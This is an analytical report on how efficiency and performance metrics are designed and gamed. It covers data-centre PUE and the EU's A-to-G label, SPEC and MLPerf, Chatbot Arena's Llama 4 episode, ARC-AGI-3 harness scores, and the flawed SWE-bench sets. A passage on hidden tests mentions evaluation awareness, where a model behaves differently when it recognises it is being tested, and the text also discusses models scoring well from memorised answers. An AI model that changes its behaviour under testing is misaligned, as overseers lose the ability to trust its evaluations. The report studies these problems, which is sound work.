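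A metric has to measure the work that servers do if it is to give credit for removing idle ones. The 2011 task force hoped to address what it called IT productivity later. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised a proposed European label based on PUE for still leaving out the efficiency of the IT equipment. There is no unit of work yet that suits a bank's database, a video service and an AI training run. AI developers can at least count FLOP, so a metric for AI could include output as well as energy, though some of the operations counted may achieve nothing.

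### Ways to flatter the figure

An operator can also report a low PUE without changing anything in the building, most simply by choosing when to measure. Suppose a site uses 1,000 kW for IT all year, and its overhead averages 250 kW but drops to 150 kW on a cold January night. Its PUE is 1.25 over the year and 1.15 that night.

The 2011 recommendations set up four categories of measurement. Categories 1 to 3 require twelve consecutive months of energy readings, which rules out the January figure. The task force kept Category 0, which is based on peak power, so that operators without the right meters could take part, though it acknowledged that a snapshot can miss the effect of changing loads. The ISO standard later kept only the three annual categories.

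Another way is to publish the PUE the designers expected. Suppose a building is designed for 1,000 kW of IT load and 200 kW of overhead, giving a PUE of 1.20. In its first year, customers fill less than a third of it, so it uses 300 kW for IT and 120 kW for overhead, and its actual PUE is 1.40. The designers may have been honest, but a press release that quotes 1.20 is giving the figure expected when the building is full. The ISO standard gives design values a separate name to distinguish them from measurements.

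Operators have the most choice in where they measure IT energy. Electricity reaches the servers through backup batteries and then through cabinets that lower its voltage and distribute it, with some energy lost at each step. An operator that measures just after the batteries counts the later losses, and any fans mounted on the racks, as IT energy. If a site uses 1,300 kW in total, with 1,040 kW leaving the batteries and 1,000 kW reaching the servers, its PUE is 1.25 measured after the batteries and 1.30 measured at the servers. Category 1 allows the first measurement and Category 3 requires the second, so a PUE is hard to interpret without its category, which many published figures omit.

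An operator can also leave energy out of the total. A site that buys chilled water from a district network needs little electricity for cooling, so its PUE looks excellent if it counts only electricity. The 2011 rules require sites to count all types of energy, weighted by the raw energy needed to supply them. Chilled water has a weight of 0.31 and electricity a weight of 1. Suppose a site uses 8,000 MWh a year for IT, 800 MWh for other electrical equipment and 2,400 MWh of chilled water. Counting only electricity gives a PUE of 1.10. The chilled water adds 744 MWh after weighting, raising the PUE to 1.19.

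The task force also ruled that solar panels don't change a site's PUE. Otherwise, an operator could subtract its own solar power from the total and make its building look more efficient. In a mixed-use building, the operator may leave out a lobby it shares with other tenants but must count one that serves only the data centre.

Each of these rules closed a gap, but together they made PUE more complicated and expensive to measure, and people had adopted it in large part because it was simple. An AI compute metric would face similar choices. A developer can leave failed training runs out of its FLOP total, just as a data-centre operator can measure at the batteries, and few readers will ask what was counted.

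### Water and carbon

PUE doesn't cover two of a data centre's main environmental impacts, so The Green Grid added similar ratios for carbon in 2010 and water in 2011. Carbon usage effectiveness (CUE) is the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. For a site that runs entirely on grid electricity, CUE equals PUE multiplied by the grid's carbon dioxide emissions per kilowatt-hour. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of IT energy.

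Ranking sites by CUE instead of PUE can reverse their order. A site with an excellent PUE of 1.1 on a coal-heavy grid that emits 800 grams per kilowatt-hour has a CUE of 880 grams. A site with a poor PUE of 1.6 on a mostly hydroelectric grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour has a CUE of 80 grams.

Water use often rises when PUE falls, because evaporating water removes heat with much less electricity than mechanical cooling does. If the site in the earlier example switched to evaporative cooling, its PUE might drop from 1.30 to 1.15, saving about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, it would also use about 9.6 million litres of water. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on whether the local river is short of water, which neither ratio measures. For years many operators published PUE but not WUE, so customers saw the improvement in PUE from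 evaporative cooling but often didn't see the extra water use.

### What happened to the average

The Uptime Institute regularly asks operators around the world for their sites' PUE. The averages fell quickly at first and have barely moved since 2013:

| Year | Average PUE |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 2.50 |
| 2011 | 1.98 |
| 2013 | 1.65 |
| 2018 | 1.58 |
| 2019 | 1.67 |
| 2020 | 1.59 |
| 2022 | 1.55 |
| 2023 | 1.58 |
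| 2024 | 1.56 |
| 2025 | 1.54 |

Overhead fell from 1.5 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt-hour of computing in 2007 to 0.65 in 2013. By 2025 it had fallen by only another 0.11.

These figures come from survey answers that nobody checked, and the respondents change from year to year. The average rose by 0.09 between 2018 and 2019. The world's data centres can't have deteriorated that much in twelve months, so much of the rise probably came from a change in respondents. Such a change can move the average by nearly as much as the whole decline since 2013. The early fall is too large to explain this way, though the 2007 figure is the least reliable because many operators weren't measuring PUE yet.

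At least part of the improvement is real. When a carmaker games a fuel test, its customers pay for the extra fuel, but an operator that misreports its PUE still pays its own energy bill and so has a separate reason to cut waste. The electricity company also meters the site's total energy use, which makes that figure hard to falsify, though the IT figure is easier to misstate.

It is much harder to say how much PUE contributed to the fall. Electricity is one of an operator's largest costs, so operators had good reason to save it even without the metric. In 2008 the American engineering society ASHRAE widened the range of air temperatures it recommended for servers, which let operators cool them less. Operators also learned to keep hot and cold air apart, and cloud companies built large new data centres designed to use outside air for cooling. Every operator could use PUE from 2007, so there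 is no obvious comparison group without it. A better test would compare similar sites that began measuring PUE at different times.

The metric probably helped operators cut overhead. At a PUE of 2.5, overhead uses more electricity than the computing, but a manager who has never measured it doesn't know that. After Google reported figures near 1.2 in 2008, engineers at other operators could tell their finance departments that such a figure was achievable. In terms of the multitask model, the measured work also lowered the operator's electricity bill, so operators had a financial reason to do it. A safety metric would often lack this advantage, since outsiders bear most of the harm.

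The average flattened partly because operators made the cheap improvements first, such as covering gaps in the floor and switching off surplus cooling units. The remaining improvements often require rebuilding the cooling system of a working data centre, which few customers would tolerate. PUE also can't go below 1.0, so an operator at 1.1 has little left to gain by lowering it and would save more by improving the servers.

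The survey also gives every site equal weight, regardless of how much energy it uses. Suppose nine old sites use 1 MW each for IT at a PUE of 1.6, and one new site uses 91 MW at 1.1. The average across sites is 1.55, but their combined PUE is about 1.15. As computing moves into very large sites, the industry can become more efficient while the survey average stays flat.

Total electricity use can rise even as PUE falls. The EU plans to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. If IT energy tripled and PUE fell from 1.5 to 1.2, total consumption would rise to 2.4 times its present level. The Brussels Times (2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres in the EU will use 114 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 68 in 2024.

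### Europe's compulsory reports

The EU has made PUE compulsory in stages. A 2023 energy-efficiency law required data centres with at least 500 kW of IT capacity to report their energy performance, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) set out what they had to send to a central European database. In an explanatory text, the European Commission said the resulting rating scheme was meant to allow comparisons between data centres, a use that the 2007 meeting had warned against.

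The public couldn't make those comparisons, because the database published only national totals. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) report in *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* that Microsoft, Amazon and others had successfully lobbied the Commission to keep site-level figures confidential. Journalists and their partners spent a year estimating those figures from planning documents, commercial records and satellite images. The Commission, which holds the official data, declined to comment on the estimates because it didn't know how the investigators had calculated them.

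According to IO+, an anonymous Commission official told journalists that only half of the roughly 770 data centres covered by the rule had reported in 2026. A compulsory metric with weak enforcement can therefore have a participation problem much like a voluntary one, and the Gujarat audits had this problem too.

### A label from A to G

On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed a public label for each site, similar to the one on European fridges. The database would generate it automatically from the operator's annual report. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, gave the full scales, and a revised draft in July left them unchanged:

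| Grade | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | up to 0.1 |
| B | up to 1.25 | up to 0.2 |
| C | up to 1.35 | up to 0.4 |
| D | up to 1.5 | up to 0.6 |
| E | up to 1.7 | up to 0.8 |
| F | up to 1.9 | up to 1.0 |
| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 |

Under this scale, the operator that let its air get warmer would move from C to B while using more electricity. The operator that removed its idle servers and cut its consumption by 18% would stay at C. Switching to evaporative cooling would raise a site's energy grade from C to A but could lower its water grade from A to G.

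The label would also cover where the electricity comes from, whether the site provides services to the grid, and whether its waste heat is ready for reuse. Each label would come with a common document explaining how climate, size and age affect the ratios. In the March draft, the label showed the grades but not the PUE and WUE values behind them. With such a label, only the Commission could check whether sites were bunching just below 1.15 or 1.25.

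The Commission also changed how operators measure the inputs. They would have to meter IT energy at the racks instead of the distribution cabinets. This should raise PUE, making it worse, because a meter closer to the servers records less IT energy, and the same total is then divided by a smaller number. The law firm Linklaters, however, expects the change to improve PUE values (*Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, 2026). Operators could also subtract the energy they use to heat waste water or air to a useful temperature before passing it on. This encourages heat reuse, but it adds a second policy goal to a ratio meant to measure overhead.

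Operators would count all fresh water instead of only drinking water, so sites that cool with river water or groundwater may get a worse grade, Linklaters notes. According to Schmidt and Joyner, a research group advising the Commission recommended in August 2025 that the label include water consumption and local scarcity, and the lobby group DigitalEurope disagreed. The March draft had a water grade per unit of IT energy but no figure for total consumption, so a very large site in a dry region could get an A.

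The rewards for a good grade may grow faster than the checks. Linklaters expects the label to affect access to green finance and decisions on public contracts. But operators would still supply the data, and the Commission has left the question of certifying or auditing it to a review due by the end of 2028. According to The Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026), operators can't challenge a rating once the database has issued it, so the accuracy of the data they submit is the main safeguard. In the gaming model described earlier, raising the reward without strengthening the checks produces more gaming. The March draft did include a field for operators to report that a third party had certified their data, and customers could start asking for this certification before the review.

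Some operators expect little to change. A spokeswoman for the Czech company České Radiokomunikace told Lupa.cz (*Ledničky, pračky a teď i datacentra*) that it already plans its new buildings to similar standards, so the rules would at most add reporting. Threshold theory predicts this for a company that would pass anyway. The label could matter more to owners of middling older sites, if a better grade would win them a customer.

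### Objections to the grades

Writing for CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, Peters (2026) objected in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* that the scheme applies the same criteria in Finland and southern Spain. The accompanying document explains the effect of the weather but doesn't change the grade. The industry itself gave essentially the same warning in 2007, and the objection is fair if the grade is supposed to show how well engineers have done their job.

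The case for adjusting grades for climate is weaker if the aim is to save energy. A data centre in Seville needs more cooling than one in Helsinki, and a company that could build in either place should take this into account. A single letter grade can't measure both the engineering and the choice of location. If the Commission adjusted grades for climate, the Seville site could get an A while using more electricity than the Helsinki site for the same computing. ENERGY STAR's size-based thresholds create the same problem for fridges.

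Peters also argued that the water grade could push operators towards cooling that uses more electricity and produces more emissions. Operators face this trade-off whether or not anyone publishes a grade, and two separate grades at least let customers see both sides of it. CCIA's claim that the scheme restricts evaporative cooling is overstated, because no site has to reach a minimum grade. The Commission's 2028 review may consider a single combined score, which would hide the trade-off and require someone to decide how much weight to give water against electricity.

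Other critics think the label is too generous about clean energy. Operators can buy guarantees of origin, which are certificates that each represent one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. Generators can sell these separately from the electricity itself. A data centre that uses one megawatt-hour every hour of the year can therefore buy 8,760 certificates from a solar farm and claim to be fully renewable, even if its electricity comes from gas on many nights. If the certificates had to match its consumption hour by hour, a farm that produced power for ten hours a day could cover at most 42% of what it used.

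The March draft was stricter. Where suitable certificates existed, they had to match consumption in 15-minute periods and come from the same electricity market zone, and most had to come from plants no more than ten years old. The July draft dropped time-matching for the basic indicator and allowed certificates from any connected zone. It moved the stricter rules to a separate indicator for new capacity. It also added nuclear power. Stan (2026) had reported in June, in *EU tells Big Tech*, that a dispute over nuclear power had delayed the label.

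IO+, drawing on EUobserver's reporting, warned that sites running on fossil fuels could earn high ratings by buying annual certificates. This is partly wrong, because the letter grades depend only on PUE and WUE, which certificates don't affect. A site on a grid powered entirely by coal can get an A for energy without buying any certificates. The loophole affects the clean-energy share on the label, which many customers may care about more than PUE. Hourly matching is practical enough for at least one government to require something close to it. A Spanish decree published on 21 November 2026 requires large data centres to cover at least 80% of the energy they use in each hour with renewables, according to OKdiario's *El BOE lo confirma* (2026).

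### Minimum standards and the label's progress

The Commission opened a consultation on minimum performance standards on the day it proposed the label, with responses due by 14 December 2026. IO+ reported proposed PUE limits of 1.5 for existing sites by 2030 and, for new sites, 1.3 by design and 1.4 in operation within three years of opening. The operating limit is looser to allow for buildings that aren't full yet. The proposal would also cap water use at 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour by 2030 and require sites to run entirely on renewable energy. If operators could meet the renewable energy requirement with annual certificates, the binding law would have the same loophole as the label.

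These limits are still some way from being law. IO+ expected them to become binding in the second quarter of 2027, but ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), published by an EU agency, gives that quarter as the planned date for a legislative proposal. The supporting study began in early 2026 and is due to run for 24 months, so the Commission may propose the standards before it has the final results.

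The label is further along. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had from 21 September to 21 November to object to the regulation, and could extend that period by two months. They can block the regulation but not amend it. They were still examining it on 9 November, according to The Legal 500, and in early December it was still unclear whether either had objected or asked for more time. If neither blocks it, the regulation takes effect 20 days after official publication, and operators should get their first labels by 15 August 2027.

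The EU is preparing a separate agreement with operators, grid companies and energy suppliers to speed up data-centre construction. A leaked draft would keep the agreement's environmental commitments voluntary, according to Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026).

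## Computer and AI benchmarks run by neutral bodies

Computer makers have long used benchmarks to measure the useful work that PUE leaves out. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for running and scoring them. In 1988 a few workstation makers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), and buyers still use its processor tests to compare machines. In May 2026 SPEC (2026) released the seventh generation of these tests, SPEC CPU 2026, with 52 benchmarks.

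Many of SPEC's members sell the products it measures. They choose the test programs, write the rules for running them and review one another's results before SPEC publishes them, an arrangement SPEC calls "competitive collaboration". SPEC is vendor-neutral only in the weak sense, but rivalry between its members partly compensates for this. A rule that favours one company's chip puts its competitors at a disadvantage. Members also employ engineers who can spot a trick in a competitor's result, though they have less reason to object to a trick they all use.

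For each program, testers divide a reference computer's running time by the tested machine's. The combined score is the geometric mean of these ratios. With ten programs, that means multiplying the ten ratios and taking the tenth root.

### Compilers tuned to one program

SPEC's first suite, from 1989, had ten programs. One of them, matrix300, only multiplied matrices (grids of numbers). According to a textbook supplement, *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, it spent 99% of its running time on a single line of code. Several companies bought or developed special compilers to speed up that line. (A compiler translates code into instructions for the processor.) If a new compiler made matrix300 run eight times as fast and left the other nine unchanged, the combined score would be multiplied by the tenth root of eight, a 23% rise, but a buyer who never multiplied matrices would notice no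 difference.

Nobody had to cheat to get this result. The program did run faster, so a back-check would have produced the same score. The same technique also helps some scientific software. The mistake was choosing matrix300 as a test program, and SPEC dropped it from its next suite in 1992.

The choice of programs can affect processor design as well as scores. SPEC notes that thousands of users of gem5, a tool for designing processors, can test their ideas on SPEC's programs. If those programs resemble what customers run, tuning a chip to do well on them should also help the customers.

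In the 1990s SPEC began to separate "base" results from "peak" results. For a base result, the tester must use the same compiler settings for every program in a given language. For a peak result, the tester can choose different settings for each program. Only peak results can use feedback-directed optimisation, which means running a program once, seeing where it spends its time and compiling it again with that knowledge. For both kinds of result, SPEC bans compiler settings that mention names from the test code.

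Companies must report base results but can omit peak ones. Buyers can look at peak if they will spend weeks tuning their software, and at base otherwise. The gap between ordinary and careful tuning can be large. Intel estimates that its 2026 compilers raise integer throughput on one of its processors by up to 73% over a basic build with an older free compiler. Intel chose that comparison to promote its compilers, so the figure is probably at the high end.

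Testers also have to disclose their settings. A result that SPEC (2025) published in December lists the memory, the compiler version and a firmware release from the month before. It also states that the tester set the machine to favour performance, which uses more power. A buyer who cares about electricity bills can take that into account.

*Achieving Consistent and Comparable CPU Evaluation Outcomes* (2024) argues that SPEC still gives testers too much freedom over the system configuration, so two published results may not be a fair comparison of two processors. It also warns that requiring everyone to use one exact configuration would hide how the processors behave in all the others.

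### SPEC's ruling on Intel's compiler

In February 2024 SPEC ruled against an optimisation in Intel's compiler that sped up xalancbmk, a test program that converts XML documents into other formats. SPEC wrote in a note on the affected results that the compiler used "a priori knowledge" to do this, meaning that the optimisation relied on facts about the test itself and would help few other programs. According to Tom's Hardware, SPEC added the note to more than 2,600 results.

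The integer suite has ten programs, so making one of them 50% faster raises the combined score by about 4%, which is often the gap between competing servers' scores. Many of the results came from server makers that had used Intel's compiler, perhaps without knowing about the optimisation.

The ruling came more than six years after SPEC released the suite, and buyers had presumably relied on many of the results by then. SPEC left those results in its database "for historical reference" (ServeTheHome, *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization*, 2024), but refused to publish new ones that used the optimisation. The penalty was mild, but SPEC did rule publicly against one of the largest companies in its industry. It could do so because its rules already covered optimisations that were too narrow.

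### MLPerf and measured power

MLPerf, which began in 2018, applies similar methods to AI systems. MLCommons, a consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, manages it. The training tests measure how long a system takes to bring a model up to a set level of quality, so a company cannot win by stopping early.

MLPerf has two divisions. In the closed division, everyone runs the same model under tight rules, so differences in the results come from the hardware and the software that runs on it. In the open division, companies can change the model, which leaves room for new ideas but makes the results hard to compare. Companies inspect one another's submissions before publication and can challenge them. In the training rounds, they can also adopt a rival's settings during the review and run the test again, so a company doesn't lose just because it chose poor settings.

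However, companies choose which MLPerf tests to enter, so the tables leave out results the companies would rather not show. Peer reviewers can catch false results, but they can't check results that were never submitted.

MLPerf Power adds energy measurement to these tests. Its framework has eleven requirements and covers devices from microwatts to megawatts (MLCommons, 2025). Where feasible, testers have to measure physical power with an analyser. They also have to include memory, connections between chips and cooling, since the AI chips alone don't account for all the energy. The result is performance per unit of power, so a slow machine can't score well just because it uses little power.

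The measurements show that speed alone is a poor guide to energy use. Suppose 64 chips train a model in 10 hours, and 128 chips take 6 hours because they spend more time exchanging data and waiting. The larger system finishes 40% sooner but uses 768 chip-hours instead of 640. If each chip draws the same power, that is 20% more energy. MLCommons found this pattern in real submissions. A ranking by training time would place the larger system higher despite its extra energy use.

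MLPerf Power may also have changed what companies do. In early rounds, companies gave up as much as 50% of their energy efficiency to raise accuracy from 99% to 99.9%. In later rounds they gave up much less, because they had learned to store numbers with fewer digits without losing much accuracy. MLCommons believes its results pushed companies to do this, but storing fewer digits also makes a model cheaper to run, so companies would probably have adopted the technique anyway. MLCommons had received 1,841 power submissions by early 2025, and the student who led the work said that about ten times as many would allow more specific recommendations.

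### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

SPEC and MLPerf can let companies see the test programs in advance because a processor doesn't memorise them. An AI model can learn the answers to a published test during training, so the body that runs the test has to keep some of the questions secret or replace them regularly.

Chatbot Arena, which university researchers started in 2023, gets new questions from the public. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from the results of its matches. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins is

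1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means winning just under 52%.

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and cited a second-place Arena score of 1417. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download. The software developer Simon Willison admitted he had missed that wording in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*.

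LMArena, as the site was known by then, released more than 2,000 matches involving the experimental version of Maverick. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the downloadable version ranked below several older rivals when LMArena tested it, and quoted a user who had found it in 32nd place.

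Meta had arguably followed the rules. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and promised to update its own policies.

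### Private testing on the leaderboard

A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond Llama 4. Several of them worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. In data on 2 million matches and 243 models, they found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased versions. By their count, Meta tested 27 such versions and Google ten on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, while academic labs tested none. A developer could see the scores of all its versions, but the public saw only the score of the one it released.

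To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The site, now called Arena, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is true, but a developer can benefit from noise if it can pick the highest of several scores. Cohere's margins of about 20 points imply a standard error of roughly 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

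The organisers estimated a boost of only about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, which is what a standard error of 5 would produce. They added that the boost fades as new votes come in after release. In their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they also criticised a simulation in the paper because its result depended entirely on the assumed spread of scores. That criticism seems fair. The paper also reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

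Fresh votes remove the benefit of luck, but a developer that tests 27 versions can also find out which one voters like best. The organisers see this as helping developers identify their best models, and it does if voters prefer the most useful answers. If voters are partly responding to length and emoticons, the developer will pick a version with more of both, and fresh votes from similar people will confirm its high score. The Llama 4 case suggests that this can raise a score by far more than 11 points.

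Developers also receive data from their models' matches. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks, as one would expect if it had learned the test more than the underlying skill. The organisers objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Singh and colleagues answer this only in part, by noting that scores on the two tests correlate very closely, but that correlation might weaken once developers train for one of them.

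The two sides also disagreed about fairness. The organisers said that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Willison thought they had not addressed the main complaint, that developers could test dozens of models and leave the poor scores unpublished.

Arena has since tightened some of its rules. By September 2025, LMArena (2025) was marking scores as preliminary if the votes predated the model's release, and listing the models it had retired. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, requires a developer that wants a score before public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, as they did for Llama 4, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

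Arena's rules don't stop developers from privately choosing the best-scoring version of a model. Under the policy in force in late 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test multiple versions, withdraw them and get the results privately. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time.

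### One model with two scores

A model's score also depends on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its steward, the ARC Prize Foundation, found that people can solve all of them. In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, using games that it doesn't publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at several levels of reasoning effort, including these three:

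| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's memory features, which keep the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories so that the model can reuse its earlier work. Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

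Both scores are real, because ARC Prize ran both tests and Astra did solve the games. The 99.9% is relevant to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's memory features. Comparing Astra with another company's model requires results from the same harness, because otherwise the difference could come from the memory software. ARC Prize therefore treats only the 62.7% as comparable with other models' scores.

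According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that it had published the comparison too. With both models on the Standard harness, the increase was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

OpenAI had already complained about the harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI found that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but the objection is reasonable. A harness can be identical for every company and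 still suit some models better than others, depending on how their developers trained them.

ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result with clear labels, much like SPEC's base and peak. The Standard harness is the common baseline, and the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tuning.

### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, which university researchers released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of the fault, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that software engineers had checked. Developers soon began quoting their models' scores on it at launch.

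On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that rejected correct fixes. One test required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

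About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, were faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so developers were competing over the last few points that a model could earn fairly.

A model could pass some of the faulty problems if it had already seen the answers, and OpenAI found signs of this too. It used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the test. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's model gave the exact fix for one problem from its identification number alone. The developers needn't have cheated, because the problems came from public software that many companies use as training data, but this exposure raised the models' scores without making them better at programming.

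OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public problems then reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported later in 2026 that about 30% of these problems were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If only about 70% of the problems were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. A model can pass a broken problem if it remembers the answer, if it guesses what the tests require, or if the tests are too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

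### The steward's tools

Hidden tests are the most direct protection against models that have learned the answers, but they require outsiders to trust whoever holds the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators, including that models become too closely fitted to the kinds of question a leaderboard favours. Hidden tests also become less secret with use, because when a steward tests a model on its developer's servers, the developer could in principle record the questions. In safety tests, a model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, even on questions it has never seen, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

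Disclosing settings complements run rules, because rules can't settle every choice in advance. SPEC's rules let companies publish estimated speeds if they label them as estimates, but every published energy figure has to come from a run that followed the rules. AI testers are starting to disclose more too. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, documents its hardware and software in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* because they can affect coding scores. It also checked its set-up by reproducing a result OpenAI had reported.

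Stewards should disclose their own decisions too. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that voters in one new source of matches tended to favour the answer on the left, and explained how Arena had corrected for it.

A benchmark's steward has some authority, even without a law, if it can reject or remove results. SPEC can refuse to publish a result, and Arena can remove a model from its leaderboard. This works when companies want to appear on the steward's list, but less well when developers run a public test themselves and announce their own scores, as they do with SWE-bench. OpenAI could stop reporting its SWE-bench scores and urge other developers to do the same, but it couldn't remove theirs.

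With planned retirement, a steward replaces a test before it stops being useful. SPEC has replaced its processor suite six times since 1989. It scheduled the 2017 version for retirement in November 2026, six months after the successor came out, which gave companies time to switch. Companies can't compare their scores on the two suites, because SPEC forbids comparisons between benchmarks. AI tests stop being useful much sooner. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months before OpenAI abandoned it, so waiting nine years to replace an AI test, as SPEC just did with its processor suite, would be far too slow.

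All of this costs money, particularly finding out when a test has become unreliable. OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench took at least 828 individual reviews by engineers, and its second took about 1,430. Few university groups could pay for that. OpenAI competes on the benchmark, so it had a stake in what the audits found.

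## Counting and reporting the compute and energy used by AI

Benchmarks can only test models that already exist. Regulators want to know sooner which models might be dangerous, so they have turned to training compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", so its developer has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. But two people can honestly count the operations in the same project and get totals on opposite sides of the threshold.

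### Two ways to count operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens. To process one token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many operations again, which makes six per parameter per token:

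training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.2×10¹³ = 7.2×10²⁴ FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Suppose the developer trains this model on 2,500 chips for 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and achieves 40% of that on average. The total is again 7.2×10²⁴ operations.

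Real estimates agree less closely than this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The design formula alone can be quite accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gave 3.8×10²⁵ operations, about 6% less than a detailed calculation.

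The design formula works badly when most of the computing goes into producing training data. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10¹³ operations to generate each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computing. In some models, each token passes through only part of the network, so the developer has to count only the active parameters.

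A developer using the hardware method can misestimate compute by choosing the wrong peak chip speed. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using the 8-bit speed for 16-bit work can double the estimate.

Utilisation is also ambiguous. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. Repeating the whole first step adds two operations per parameter per token, or 2.4×10²⁴ in this example. If the run still takes twelve weeks, the chips do 9.6×10²⁴ operations and run at 53% of their peak speed, but the operations that the design formula counts use only 40% of peak. A developer could report either percentage as its utilisation, and the two give different compute totals.

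### What the rule books leave out

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are leading developers, would leave out these repeated calculations because they save memory without improving the model. It would also leave out discarded versions and branches because they don't go into the final model. It accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Its brief has no rule on synthetic data (training material generated by a model) or teacher models (stronger models used to train a new one).

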